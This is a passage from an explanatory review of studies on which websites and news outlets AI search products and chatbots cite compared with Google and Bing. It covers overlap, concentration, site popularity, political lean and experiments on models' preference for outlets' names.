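These results are compatible. Xu and colleagues counted about 32 links on each first page, many more than the usual ten results, so a cited site had more chances to match. Huang and colleagues pooled all their questions before comparing, and two systems can cite the same 100 sites most often overall but still cite different ones for a particular question.

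### How far the AI products depart from search

In the broadest comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries on Google, Bing and six AI products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of Google search. About 13,000 were keywords trending in the United States in July and August 2025. Another 40,500 were related questions that Google suggested for those keywords, and the rest were controversial questions from Quora.

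The AI products gave 4.3 links per answer, leading to 3.4 different sites, while a page of search results gave 10.3 links to 7.3 different sites. Of all the sites in the data, 38% appeared in both kinds of search, 37% only in the AI products, and 25% only in Google or Bing.

The 37% is the share of cited sites that Google and Bing don't show, not of the links in a typical answer, so a site that one product cited once counts as much as Wikipedia. Copilot supplied nearly half of the AI products' links, about 1.03 million of 2.18 million, so the figure may reflect Copilot more than ChatGPT.

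For each question, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the share of a search engine's sites that each AI answer cited. Perplexity cited 41% of Google's sites, Copilot 18%, Gemini and ChatGPT 12% each, and Grok 6%. The lengths of the lists partly explain these figures, since an answer that cites 3.4 sites can cover at most about half of a results page with 7.3. All five products overlapped less with Bing than with Google, even Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Bing.

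The sites that appeared in both kinds of search tended to rank high. Google's first result accounted for 14.5% of the matches with Google, and Bing's first result for 23.3% of the matches with Bing. An even spread over ten results would have put 10% of the matches at each position.

Overlap is also low when people ask what to buy. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models 1,000 requests for consumer rankings, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", and compared the cited sites with Google's top ten results. The average Jaccard similarity was 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0% for GPT-4o. If both lists have ten sites, a similarity of about 15% means that two or three sites appear in both. For more than half of the requests, GPT-4o and Google had no sites in common.

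Overlap with ordinary search results on shopping searches is a poor guide to overlap on political questions, because many sites review the same products. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the Jaccard similarity between AI Overviews and ordinary results was 8% for retail searches but 24% for debate questions such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?" Gemini's similarity to Google's ordinary results rose much less, from 8% to 11%.

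Kirsten and colleagues collected Google's first 100 results for each query in September 2025 to test whether overlap is low because AI products take sites from further down the same list. On average, 53% of the sites in an AI Overview were outside the top ten, and 27% were outside the top 100. Lower-ranked results can therefore account for only about half of the sites missing from the top ten. Gemini and the search version of GPT-4o overlapped with Google even less. A version of GPT-4o that could decide whether to search had almost no overlap, mainly because it seldom searched and usually cited nothing.

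Some of the difference is also random. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 queries twice at the same moment, the Jaccard similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Gemini's similarity to Google was 0.16, so chance variation explains only part of the gap. Collecting the two lists weeks apart will exaggerate the gap, because the links change over time. Kirsten and colleagues found that only 45% of Google's ordinary links and 18% of those in AI Overviews stayed the same over two months.

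Different sites don't necessarily give readers different information. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the topics that came up for each query, then checked which of them each system mentioned. Google's titles and extracts covered 78% of the topics, and the AI products covered between 71% and 78%. The first five Google results were usually enough to reach high coverage. But for a given query, each AI product shared only 60% to 68% of its topics with Google, and the overlap was lowest for vague or ambiguous queries. The method doesn't compare positions on a topic, so two answers on voter ID that both mention turnout would match on that topic even if they disagreed about whether turnout falls.

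### Which kinds of site gain and lose

Google's AI Overviews and Gemini seem less likely than ordinary Google search to cite government and education sites. Grossman and colleagues listed every page that any of the three systems returned for a question, then estimated which features made each system more likely to cite a page. They compared pages only within the same question and adjusted for the site's popularity and subject. The difference was statistically significant for both AI products, but in a sample this large, a significant difference can still be too small for most readers to notice.

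Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the latest elections, was known for. AI Overviews and Gemini both cited official sources such as congress.gov less often than Google search did. AI Overviews more often cited the New York Times, Politico and AP, while Gemini more often cited Grokipedia and Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias.

Health questions give a more mixed result. In Agnoli and colleagues' data, the Cleveland Clinic received 8.0% of Google's top-five results but 4.7% of the citations in AI Overviews, and Britain's National Health Service received 3.1% and 1.5%. The share of WebMD, a commercial site, rose from 1.4% to 2.0%. But the most common source, the US National Institutes of Health, had about 12% of both. The comparison may also exaggerate the losses, because it sets Google's top five results against every citation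 in an AI Overview, an average of 8.5 where there were any. If Google puts its most trusted health sites first, its lower results would also include a larger share of commercial sites.

Huang and colleagues, who used general questions and didn't adjust for other features, found that government and institutional sites received a similar share of links, about 7% to 9%, from Google search, AI Overviews and GPT-4o mini with web search. The evidence that AI answers cite official sites less often is therefore strongest for Google's own AI products, and it doesn't extend to every chatbot or subject.

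OpenAI's models cite social media and discussion forums far less often than Google's systems do. In Huang and colleagues' study, these sites supplied 13.4% of Google's ordinary links, 8.5% of the links in AI Overviews and 0.1% of GPT-4o mini's links. Encyclopedias and other reference sites supplied 27.3% of GPT-4o mini's links, compared with about 10% for Google's two systems, and news outlets supplied 7.2%, compared with about 2%. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in 300 questions about consumer electronics, where user-written sites made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's.

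The pages that chatbots cite also tend to be newer. For consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found a median age of 62 days for Claude's sources and 130 days for Google's. For cars, the medians were 148 and 493 days. But they could date only 62% of Google's electronics pages and 44% of its car pages, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### Concentration across all sites and within the news

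Zhang and colleagues found that citations from all six AI products were less concentrated than the results of Google and Bing. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that 20 outlets received two-thirds of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

Both can be true because news is a small part of what chatbots cite. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited Reuters more than any other news outlet, but it received only about 4% of all their citations. If most of the rest are scattered across hundreds of shops, clinics and universities, overall concentration will be low. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's 2026 data, which cover every kind of site, about 30% of ChatGPT's citations went to the 25 domains it cited most.

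Ordinary search results are also highly concentrated, because the same general-purpose sites keep appearing. In Huang and colleagues' data, Wikipedia appeared on 81% of Google's first pages, Reddit on 42% and Facebook on 36%. For trending searches, Xu and colleagues found that the five most frequent sites received 47% of first-page links but only 20% of the citations in AI Overviews. A chatbot's citations can therefore look varied by comparison even if it relies on very few newspapers.

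The ranking also makes the difference in overall concentration look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each product's Gini index differed from those of Google and Bing by more than chance would explain. Gemini and Grok differed from both, ChatGPT differed only from Google, and AI Mode, Copilot and Perplexity didn't differ reliably from either. Gemini and Grok also cited the fewest links, and a smaller sample tends to lower the index.

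Citations can be spread over many sites across thousands of questions while each answer cites only a few. Someone who asks ChatGPT about voter ID sees a handful of sites, even if another person's question about gardening brings up different ones.

None of these figures shows whether chatbots narrow the range of news compared with search. A study would need to put the same news questions to both and measure concentration among the news links alone. Zhang and colleagues came closest by comparing how prominently 2,675 news sites featured in each kind of search. The differences centred near zero, but ChatGPT cited Reuters and AP more often, while Google and Bing featured CNN and USA Today more prominently.

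### Whether AI products cite less popular sites

Researchers usually measure a site's popularity by its position in Tranco, a public ranking that combines several estimates of web traffic. The most visited site ranks first, so a higher number means a less popular site. The table compares three studies that used Tranco.

| Measure | Google search | Google's AI search | Gemini | OpenAI | Perplexity |
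|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank (Zhang and colleagues) | 41,428 | 43,119 (AI Mode) | 64,121 | 40,442 (ChatGPT) | 48,208 |
| Median rank (same study) | 746 | 1,809 (AI Mode) | 3,805 | 713 (ChatGPT) | 1,362 |
| Sites in the top million (Kirsten and colleagues) | 89% | 85% (AI Overviews) | 83% | 86% (GPT-4o Search) | 84% |
| Sources in the top 1,000 (Grossman and colleagues) | 37.8% | 36.5% (AI Overviews) | 27.9% | not tested | not tested |

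Gemini cited less popular sites than Google search in all three studies, and Perplexity did so in both studies that included it. ChatGPT cited sites about as popular as Google's. The claim that AI products cite obscure sites therefore fits Gemini in these data, but not ChatGPT.

Whether AI products cite less popular sites than ordinary search depends on the search engine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every product except ChatGPT does, but their averages support this for Google and not for Bing, whose mean rank was 48,125. AI Mode and Grok (42,847) cited more popular sites than Bing, and Perplexity was about level with it. Only Gemini and Copilot (69,054) cited less popular sites than both search engines. These averages leave out the most obscure sites, because Tranco had a rank for only about half of the sites each product cited.

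In Kirsten and colleagues' results, two measures of popularity conflicted for the same model. The version of GPT-4o that decided when to search had the smallest share of cited sites in the top million, at 81%. But the median rank of its ranked sites was 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google, so it cited more unranked sites and also more very popular ones.

The most prominent links can also differ in popularity from the rest. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the share of all sources that were among the 1,000 most popular sites differed by only 1.3 percentage points between AI Overviews and Google search. For the top source alone, the share was 52.7% for Google, 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. An AI Overview shows three sources before the user clicks for more, so readers often see the less popular sites first.

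In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) report the opposite for AI Overviews. They ran searches in 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites significantly more often than ordinary results did. They measured popularity with a list from the technology company Cisco instead of Tranco, and searched in English even in countries where most people search in other languages. Grossman and colleagues' main sample came from a simulated phone in New Jersey in December 2025. A gap of 1.3 percentage points is small enough that a different popularity list or set of countries could reverse it.

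## Testing whether the cited outlets lean left or right

A chatbot's citations can appear to lean left or right depending on how researchers score the outlets and which baseline they use. Two reasonable scoring methods can rate the same outlet differently.

### How researchers score an outlet

Some political leaning scores are based on an outlet's audience. *DomainDemo* (2025), a dataset of links that people shared on Twitter, compares the people who shared an outlet's articles with everyone in the dataset. Scores range from −1 to 1, and an outlet's score is negative if its sharers include a higher proportion of Democrats than the whole dataset, or positive if they include a higher proportion of Republicans. CNN scores −0.132. A score of zero means that the outlet's sharers have the same political mix as the whole dataset, which may not be evenly split between the parties.

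This method can score thousands of sites without anyone judging their content. But it can't distinguish an outlet that argues for the left from one that Democrats like for other reasons. The left-leaning outlets on Yang's lists include BioMed Central, which publishes medical journals, and the music magazine Pitchfork. People also share articles to attack them, and the method counts those shares the same way.

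Other scores come from raters. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an American website that rates more than 9,200 outlets, scores each from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). According to Aral and colleagues, who used these ratings, an outlet's positions on economic policy and its social values each make up 35% of the score, while the balance of its news reporting and its editorials each make up 15%. Raters can notice a slant that an audience measure would miss, but their scores depend on where they think the centre lies.

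The two methods classify NBC News differently. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) classes outlets below −3.5 on MBFC's scale as left-leaning, and NBC scores −3.6. Yang, who used audience scores, counted NBC as centrist. Yang's centre category is wide, running from −0.33 to 0.33, and includes the New York Times, the Guardian and the Daily Mail, although few British readers would put the last two in the same category.

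Many cited sites have no score. In Zhang and colleagues' data, MBFC had rated 29% of the sites that ChatGPT cited and 9% of those in Bing's results. About half of the available ratings were labels such as "left-centre" with no number, so the researchers gave those outlets the average score for their category.

Reliability ratings involve similar judgements. MBFC's rating for factual reporting combines failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%), so a very partisan outlet loses some points for partisanship alone. The company NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list that sorts frequently discussed sources into categories from "generally reliable" to "deprecated".

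An outlet's leaning score also doesn't describe the particular article that a chatbot cites. A newspaper's report on a court ruling gets the same score as its columnist's attack on that ruling. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to check the sources behind an Icelandic information service's answers about the European Union. The reviewers objected to eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news site that 61% of Icelanders consider politically independent. Every Vísir page they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public.

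### The lean of news citations in spring 2025

In Yang's data, most news citations went to centrist outlets, a substantial minority went to left-leaning ones, and almost none went to right-leaning ones.

| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre, as printed | Right-leaning | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Google | 26.3% | 75.2% | 0.8% | 102.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 72.8% | 1.2% | 97.6% |

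The printed figures for Google and Perplexity can't both be right, because neither set adds up to 100%. Exchanging their centre shares brings the totals to 99.9% and 100.0%, so Yang probably swapped them by mistake. The left-leaning and right-leaning shares look unaffected. The preprint's submission history lists only the original version of July 2025, so the figures haven't been corrected there.

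OpenAI's models had the smallest left-leaning share, yet they cited about 48 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one, compared with about 33 for Google and 20 for Perplexity. OpenAI's ratio is so high because right-leaning sources made up just 0.3% of its news citations, or about 20 of 7,600 links. No right-leaning outlet was among any provider's 20 most-cited outlets.

Some of the left-leaning share comes from foreign outlets whose scores mean little. Yang's scores reflect the habits of American Democrats and Republicans on Twitter, and they class El País, Le Monde and the Russian site RBC as left-leaning. Together these three received 3.9% of OpenAI's news citations, at least a quarter of its left-leaning share. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) assigns no leaning to its European and Chinese outlets because no reliable measure exists for them.

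The overall lean could also reflect what people asked. To check this, Yang analyzed 9,098 answers using linear regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. One model predicted the percentage of an answer's news citations that went to left-leaning outlets, and another predicted the percentage that went to right-leaning outlets. The factors included the provider, the user's country, the answer's length, and the question's topic, wording and purpose.

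With every factor at zero or its reference value, the models estimate a left-leaning share of 18.5% and a right-leaning share of 2.5%. That baseline is impossible, since it describes an answer that has no citations but still cites news. The gap remains in a more realistic case. If an American user opens a conversation by asking Perplexity for a recommendation and gets nine links, one of them to a news outlet, the estimates are about 17% and 2%. Google's left-leaning share was about 4 percentage points higher than Perplexity's, and OpenAI's was about 3 points lower. None of the ten question topics had a detectable effect on the left-leaning share.

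The user's country affected the left-leaning share more than the provider did. The share was about 10 points higher for users in Russia than in the United States, and 7.5 points higher for users in China. Since RBC and the Chinese portal Sina both count as left-leaning, these differences probably reflect links to local outlets rather than a stronger preference for the left.

Yang concludes that the lean comes mainly from the AI systems rather than the questions. The regression supports only the narrower conclusion that the recorded features of the questions don't account for it. Yang had no data on which outlets had covered each subject, so the regression would look the same whether a system passed over suitable right-leaning articles or had few to find. Most of the questions weren't political, so the results are weak evidence about answers on political subjects such as voter ID.

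### Comparing chatbots with search engines and Google News

Ordinary search results also lean left by the same measures. Zhang and colleagues found that average and median MBFC scores were below zero, meaning left of center, for Google and Bing as well as for all six AI products they tested. A chatbot can therefore cite mostly left-leaning outlets and still be similar to what its users would have found through a search engine.

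Zhang and colleagues single out Gemini and Grok. Of the rated sites that Gemini cited, 6.4% scored below −5, which the researchers call far left or extreme left. Only 16% of Grok's answers were neutral, the lowest share among the products studied, but the researchers count an answer as neutral only if its sources' scores average exactly zero. This is a poor test, because an answer whose sources average −0.2 fails just as one averaging −8 does, and an answer that cites one site at −9 and another at +9 passes. The 16% figure also doesn't show which way Grok leans.

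Aral and colleagues compared Google's AI Overviews with ordinary Google results and found that the Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which supplied the ratings of political lean, had rated only about a fifth of the sites, and none of the study's seven search categories was politics. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that adding AI to a search engine always moves its sources to the left.

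Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, also found that the direction of the lean depended on the product. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, from the war in Gaza to sea-level rise. They chose these models because their developer interfaces offered web search, so the models could find current articles instead of relying on memory. They compared the results with Google News on the same topics and days.

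GPT-4o-mini and Claude linked to outlets further right than Google News did, while Gemini linked to outlets slightly further left. The differences were small, at most about 0.2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Telling the models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing did not significantly change the results.

A chatbot's sources can be further right on average than those of Google News without being right-wing. Google News featured the New York Times and the Guardian, which MBFC places left of centre, much more prominently than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini gave more prominence to Reuters, the Associated Press and the Financial Times. Replacing the Guardian with Reuters moves the average to the right even if no conservative outlet gains links. This fits Yang's finding that OpenAI's models relied heavily on news agencies and had the smallest left-leaning share.

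Other evidence does point to a shift to the left. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 2024 news articles labelled as left- or right-leaning and tested which ones language models cited. The models cited left-leaning sources notably more often than standard retrieval programs did, including BM25, which ranks documents by how well their words match the query. Using a fixed collection makes it easier to isolate the model's own selection of sources, but it can't reproduce everything that happens when a chatbot searches the live web.

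GPT models that checked political claims with web search also tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The most common pair of scores was a NewsGuard score of 100 and an audience score of −0.3. Those scores belonged to PolitiFact, which had rated the claims the models were checking. Under Yang's cut-offs, an audience score of −0.3 would count as centrist.

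### A rightward lean in Iceland

Einarsson and colleagues studied an Icelandic service that answered 287 questions before the country's 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. When the service used Google's Gemini models to search the open web, the Icelandic news outlets it cited had audiences to the right of the population.

The researchers scored outlets with a representative national survey from 2024. For each outlet, they subtracted the share of its readers on the left from the share on the right, and compared the result with the same figure for the whole population. The difference averaged +0.17 across the citations, and 57% of the citations went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster, which is Iceland's most widely used news source and the one the public considers most independent.

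These results cover only the 153 citations that matched an outlet in the survey, probably about a tenth of the total. They also depended on how the researchers ran the system. In a separate run a few days apart from the main one, the researchers put the same questions to the same model with nearly the same instructions, but asked it to return its citations as a structured list. The audiences of the outlets cited in that run matched the population almost exactly, at −0.01. RÚV received 50 citations in each of two versions of the test.

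The Icelandic case is good evidence that a chatbot's news citations don't always lean left, and that a country's most trusted newsroom can be overlooked. Because the rightward lean disappeared after a change that no user would notice, the case is weak evidence that Gemini leans right in Icelandic. A lean measured in a single run elsewhere could disappear just as easily.

### What answers mention

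A chatbot can cite left-leaning outlets and still mention mostly right-wing politicians, since those outlets write about them too. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied mentions instead of citations. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they put neutral questions, such as which party to vote for, to ChatGPT, Copilot and four search engines. They counted the parties, politicians and issues that appeared in the chatbots' answers and in the search engines' headlines and web addresses. Copilot could search the live web, but ChatGPT could not, so ChatGPT's results reflect its training more than its use of sources.

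In Europe, the search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. The radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points above its result in the previous election, 30 points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than votes or polls would predict, but not more than the media did. Whether ChatGPT's answers count as biased therefore depends on whether a chatbot should mention parties in proportion to their support or to their news coverage.

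Measuring mentions can reverse a product's apparent lean. Before the American election, 83% of the classified issues in Google's results were ones that mattered more to Republican voters. In Zhang and colleagues' data from the following year, the sites in Google's results leaned left on average. The two studies used different questions, but even with the same questions, both results could be true, because a left-leaning newspaper can write often about immigration. Damião and colleagues didn't record whether mentions were favourable, so a high count could come from hostile coverage. They also had only 205 chatbot answers.

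### How the baseline can change the result

A researcher could use an even split, a page of search results, the public's reading habits, or the reliable outlets that covered the subject as the baseline. Suppose a chatbot answers a large set of questions about voter ID laws and provides 100 news citations, with 40 to left-leaning outlets, 52 to centrist ones and 8 to right-leaning ones. Its net lean, the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share, is −32 points.

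If the public spends 30% of its news-reading time on left-leaning outlets, 35% on centrist ones and 35% on right-leaning ones, its net lean is +5 (35 minus 30), and the citations are 37 points further left.

But not every outlet covers voter ID, and there is good reason for a chatbot not to cite outlets that often get facts wrong. Suppose 120 outlets covered the laws: 36 left-leaning, 48 centrist and 36 right-leaning. A rating organisation considers 50 of them reliable: 20 left-leaning, 25 centrist and 5 right-leaning. The net lean of the reliable outlets is −30, so the chatbot's citations are only 2 points further left than those outlets.

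| Baseline | Left | Centre | Right | Net lean | Chatbot further left by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time the public spends reading | 30% | 35% | 35% | +5 | 37 points |
| All outlets that covered the laws | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 32 points |
| Reliable outlets, first rating | 40% | 50% | 10% | −30 | 2 points |
| Reliable outlets, second rating | 33% | 42% | 25% | −8 | 24 points |

The reliability rating accounts for nearly all of the difference. The rating organisation approved 20 of the 36 left-leaning outlets but only 5 of the 36 right-leaning ones. The last row shows what would happen if a second organisation approved the same left-leaning and centrist outlets but 15 right-leaning ones. The same chatbot citations would again look clearly skewed.

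### Missing views or a by-product of selection

The real figures can be read as showing that chatbots deprive their users of conservative views. This matters on questions like whether states should require identification at the polls, which depend partly on values, such as how to weigh easy access against protection from fraud. A high reliability rating doesn't qualify a newspaper to settle such questions. A reader whose sources are all centrist or left-leaning may learn the conservative case only from its opponents, or not at all, even if the chatbot selected those sources by a fair rule.

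The lean may instead be a by-product of choosing sources that are reliable, available and in the right language. Damião and colleagues point out that raters class many widely trusted American outlets as left-leaning. A system that favours trusted outlets would then cite more left-leaning ones even if it ignored politics.

Yang's figures support part of this explanation. OpenAI's models had the highest share of citations to high-quality outlets (96.2%), followed by Google's (92.2%) and Perplexity's (89.7%). Their right-leaning shares follow the opposite order, at 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.2%, as we would expect if selecting for quality removes right-leaning outlets. But selecting for quality doesn't explain the left-leaning citations, because OpenAI's models cited high-quality outlets most often and also had the smallest left-leaning share. A model can cite reliable sources without favoring left-leaning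 ones, especially when news agencies are available. Similarly, Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's sources were both more factual and further to the right than those of Google News, by MBFC's ratings.

Bridgman and Owen found that when a newspaper charges for a story, a chatbot often finds a free version elsewhere, so the political lean of the cited outlets could depend on which outlets use paywalls. But they also saw models cite some paywalled pages directly, and the Financial Times, which charges for most of its articles, was OpenAI's third most cited news outlet in Yang's data. None of these studies measured how much paywalls change the political mix.

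Selecting sources for reliability isn't neutral if the reliability ratings are slanted, and they could be. Failed fact checks make up 40% of MBFC's factual rating, and fact-checkers choose which claims to examine. If they examined conservative outlets more often, those outlets would fail more checks even if they were equally accurate. A conservative may also hesitate to accept PolitiFact as a neutral judge because Democrats share its articles more than Republicans do, although who shares its articles doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct.

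One way to test the objection is to repeat the analysis with ratings from a different source. When Minici and colleagues used MBFC, the outlets Claude cited were rated slightly less factual than those in Google News, and the outlets Gemini cited were rated about the same. When they used the Wikipedia editors' list, the outlets cited by all three models were rated more reliable than those in Google News. Conclusions about reliability can therefore depend on who rates the outlets, but this comparison doesn't show whether either set of ratings is politically slanted.

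Another test is to compare experts' judgements with those of the general public. In Iceland, the outlets whose pages the reviewers rejected most often were also among those the public considered least independent of political interests. Because the survey covered people of all political views, its agreement with the reviewers is some evidence against a bias peculiar to academics. This evidence is limited because an outlet can be both partisan and accurate. In addition, the five reviewers were social science students, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had views on Europe that affected their judgement.

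A stricter test would compare left- and right-leaning outlets that have the same reliability rating and covered the same subject. In the invented example, if all the citations went to outlets that passed the first rating, the chatbot cited each left-leaning outlet 2 times on average and each right-leaning one 1.6 times. Yang and Zhang and colleagues measured lean and reliability separately and didn't count the outlets available for each question, so their results don't allow this comparison. The comparison would be informative even if the ratings were unfair to the right, because right-leaning outlets that passed an unfair test would, if anything, be more reliable than left-leaning ones with the same score. If a chatbot still cited them much less often, their reliability could not be the reason.

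## Finding out why some outlets are cited more than others

Even a fair comparison between outlets with equal ratings would show only that a chatbot passes over some of them, and not why. An outlet can drop out before the language model sees any pages or afterwards, so the share of answers that cite it is a product of two numbers:

$$\text{share of answers citing it} = \text{share of searches that find it} \times \text{share of those in which the model cites it}$$

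Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 100 questions about voter ID laws. The search returns outlet A for 60 of them, and the model cites A in 30 answers. The search returns outlet B for 10, and the model cites B in 5. The search returns outlet C for 60, and the model cites C in 5. B and C have the same number of citations, but the count doesn't show that the reasons differ. B has few because the search rarely returns it. When it does, the model cites B half the time, the same rate as for A. The search returns C as often as A, but the model usually doesn't cite it.

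Visible links show only how often each outlet ends up being cited. Yang acknowledges that an observational study of these systems can't identify what causes their citation patterns. Logs of the pages a chatbot's search found would help, but companies release different parts of them, and Strauss and colleagues concluded that OpenAI trims its logs. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, reports that developer interfaces and consumer products differ in whether they display any websites and in which ones they display, so a log from one is weak evidence about the other.

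Experiments can better show why a model cites some outlets more than others. A researcher gives the model a fixed set of pages and changes one thing, such as the name of the outlet on each page, whether the name is visible, or the order of the pages. If the model then cites different pages, the researcher knows the cause.

### Testing whether the outlet's name matters

Dai and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to how a chatbot cites news. For each of 1,340 news events from 2024, they paired a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one, using labels from AllSides, an American website that rates political bias. Each model received a question and two passages of about 90 words with the outlets' names, and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers ran every question with the passages in both orders, so that any tendency to cite the first one would cancel out. Human reviewers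 checked 50 of the pairs and judged the two passages equally relevant in 94% of them.

The researchers scored each model by

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{L - R}{L + R} \times 100\%$$

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. All five models scored above zero, from 5.0% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 10.6% for the larger. GPT-4o scored 9.2%, which means about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones.

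Most of this lean came from the outlets' names. When the researchers removed the names, the scores fell substantially, though a slight lean to the left remained. When they swapped the names but kept the text, the scores fell again by about the same amount. We would expect two equal drops if the text contributes an amount *c* and the names an amount *n*, because the three versions would then score *c* + *n*, *c* and *c* − *n*. GPT-4o could identify an outlet's politics from its name 99.8% of the time, but from the text alone only 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

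Standard retrieval programs scored between −2.8% and 1.6% on the same articles, and swapping the names barely changed their scores. So in this experiment, the lean arose when the language model chose what to cite.

The effect is far smaller than the imbalance in live citations. In the test, GPT-4o cited 1.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, compared with about 48 to 1 for OpenAI's models in Yang's data. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the test always supplied one article from each side and a model that cited both scored near zero. Still, a preference of this size seems unlikely to produce the live imbalance unless the search also finds few right-leaning articles.

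*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (February 2026) tested 12 models by having them choose an article rather than cite one. In one test, the models compared two news stories that had the same meaning but different outlets' names, and picked the one they judged to have higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would favour each outlet about half the time. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets and largely agreed on which, while the smallest models had weak preferences.

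In another part, the models chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 real events. They picked right-leaning articles less often when the outlets' names were shown than when they were hidden. They picked these articles more often once the researchers relabelled them with the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. As in Dai and colleagues' test, the outlet's name affected the choice in addition to any preference about the content.

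A preference for certain names isn't necessarily a mistake. When two stories are otherwise equivalent, the outlet's name is the only evidence of which is more trustworthy, and a model asked about journalistic standards has reason to use it. Some preferences also varied sensibly with the subject. Models favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when choosing a medical paper, but only 19% of the time when choosing a paper on computer vision. Preferences among news outlets varied less by subject, perhaps because most outlets cover a wide range of subjects.

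Other preferences depended on details unrelated to quality. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given the service's name, but only 53% when given its handle on X. An outlet's chances of being cited may therefore depend on whether the search results include a recognisable name.

The source of the preferences is still unclear. The researchers searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings, so the number of mentions doesn't explain the rankings.

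### A larger test on products, hotels and papers

In both news experiments, the researchers chose the pages. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 12 models that searched the web themselves, with up to ten results per search. The models handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, but none for news.

A separate language model, which couldn't see the websites' names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, rotating every list so that each result appeared once in every position. They used these comparisons to estimate how much more often a model chose results from one website than from an average one. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar shop.

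They next compared results where one met one requirement fewer than the other. Suppose a user wants a steel kettle that holds 1.7 litres and costs under $40, and one listing meets all three conditions while another costs too much. Among the cases where the model chose only one of the two, the median rates at which it chose the worse result were:

| Website of the worse result | Website of the better result | Model chose the worse result |
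|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The gap is very large, but not all of it comes from the websites' names. The researchers classified websites as preferred or avoided by how often models chose them in the same runs. If Walmart's listings have clearer descriptions, for example, models would choose them more often for that reason, and Walmart would still count as preferred.

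Two further tests measured the effect of a website's name and address. When the researchers restored hidden names and web addresses to the same lists, preferred websites gained 5.8 percentage points on average and avoided ones lost 5.9. In the ordinary searches, the median preference scores for the most common websites were +15 points for preferred ones and −18 for avoided ones. Those scores cover a narrower group of websites, but the comparison suggests that the name and address account for less than half of the preference. The researchers also swapped the websites on pairs of results. Depending on the model, the same product was 19 to 65 points more likely to be chosen when it carried the preferred shop's address. The effect was 3 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers.

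Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference could form. They trained three smaller models to pick the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop name. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When it had the better product in only 20% of the examples, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. A chatbot could learn to favour Reuters in the same way if its training rewarded accurate answers and many of those cited Reuters, though nobody has shown that this occurred.

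The models also relied more on a shop's name when information was missing. When listings didn't show a price, the models assumed a preferred shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share by 3 to 28 points. Chatbots often see only an extract of a news article, so they may similarly rely more on the outlet's reputation.

The general finding carries over to news, because both news experiments also found that changing a name changes the choice, but the 68% figure doesn't. A shopper can check whether a kettle costs less than $40, but no similar checklist ranks two reports on voter ID laws. A shopper also usually wants one kettle, while an answer can cite six articles. Finally, an outlet's track record is evidence about a report that the reader can't verify, so relying on track records is more defensible for news than for kettles.

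### What happens before the model chooses

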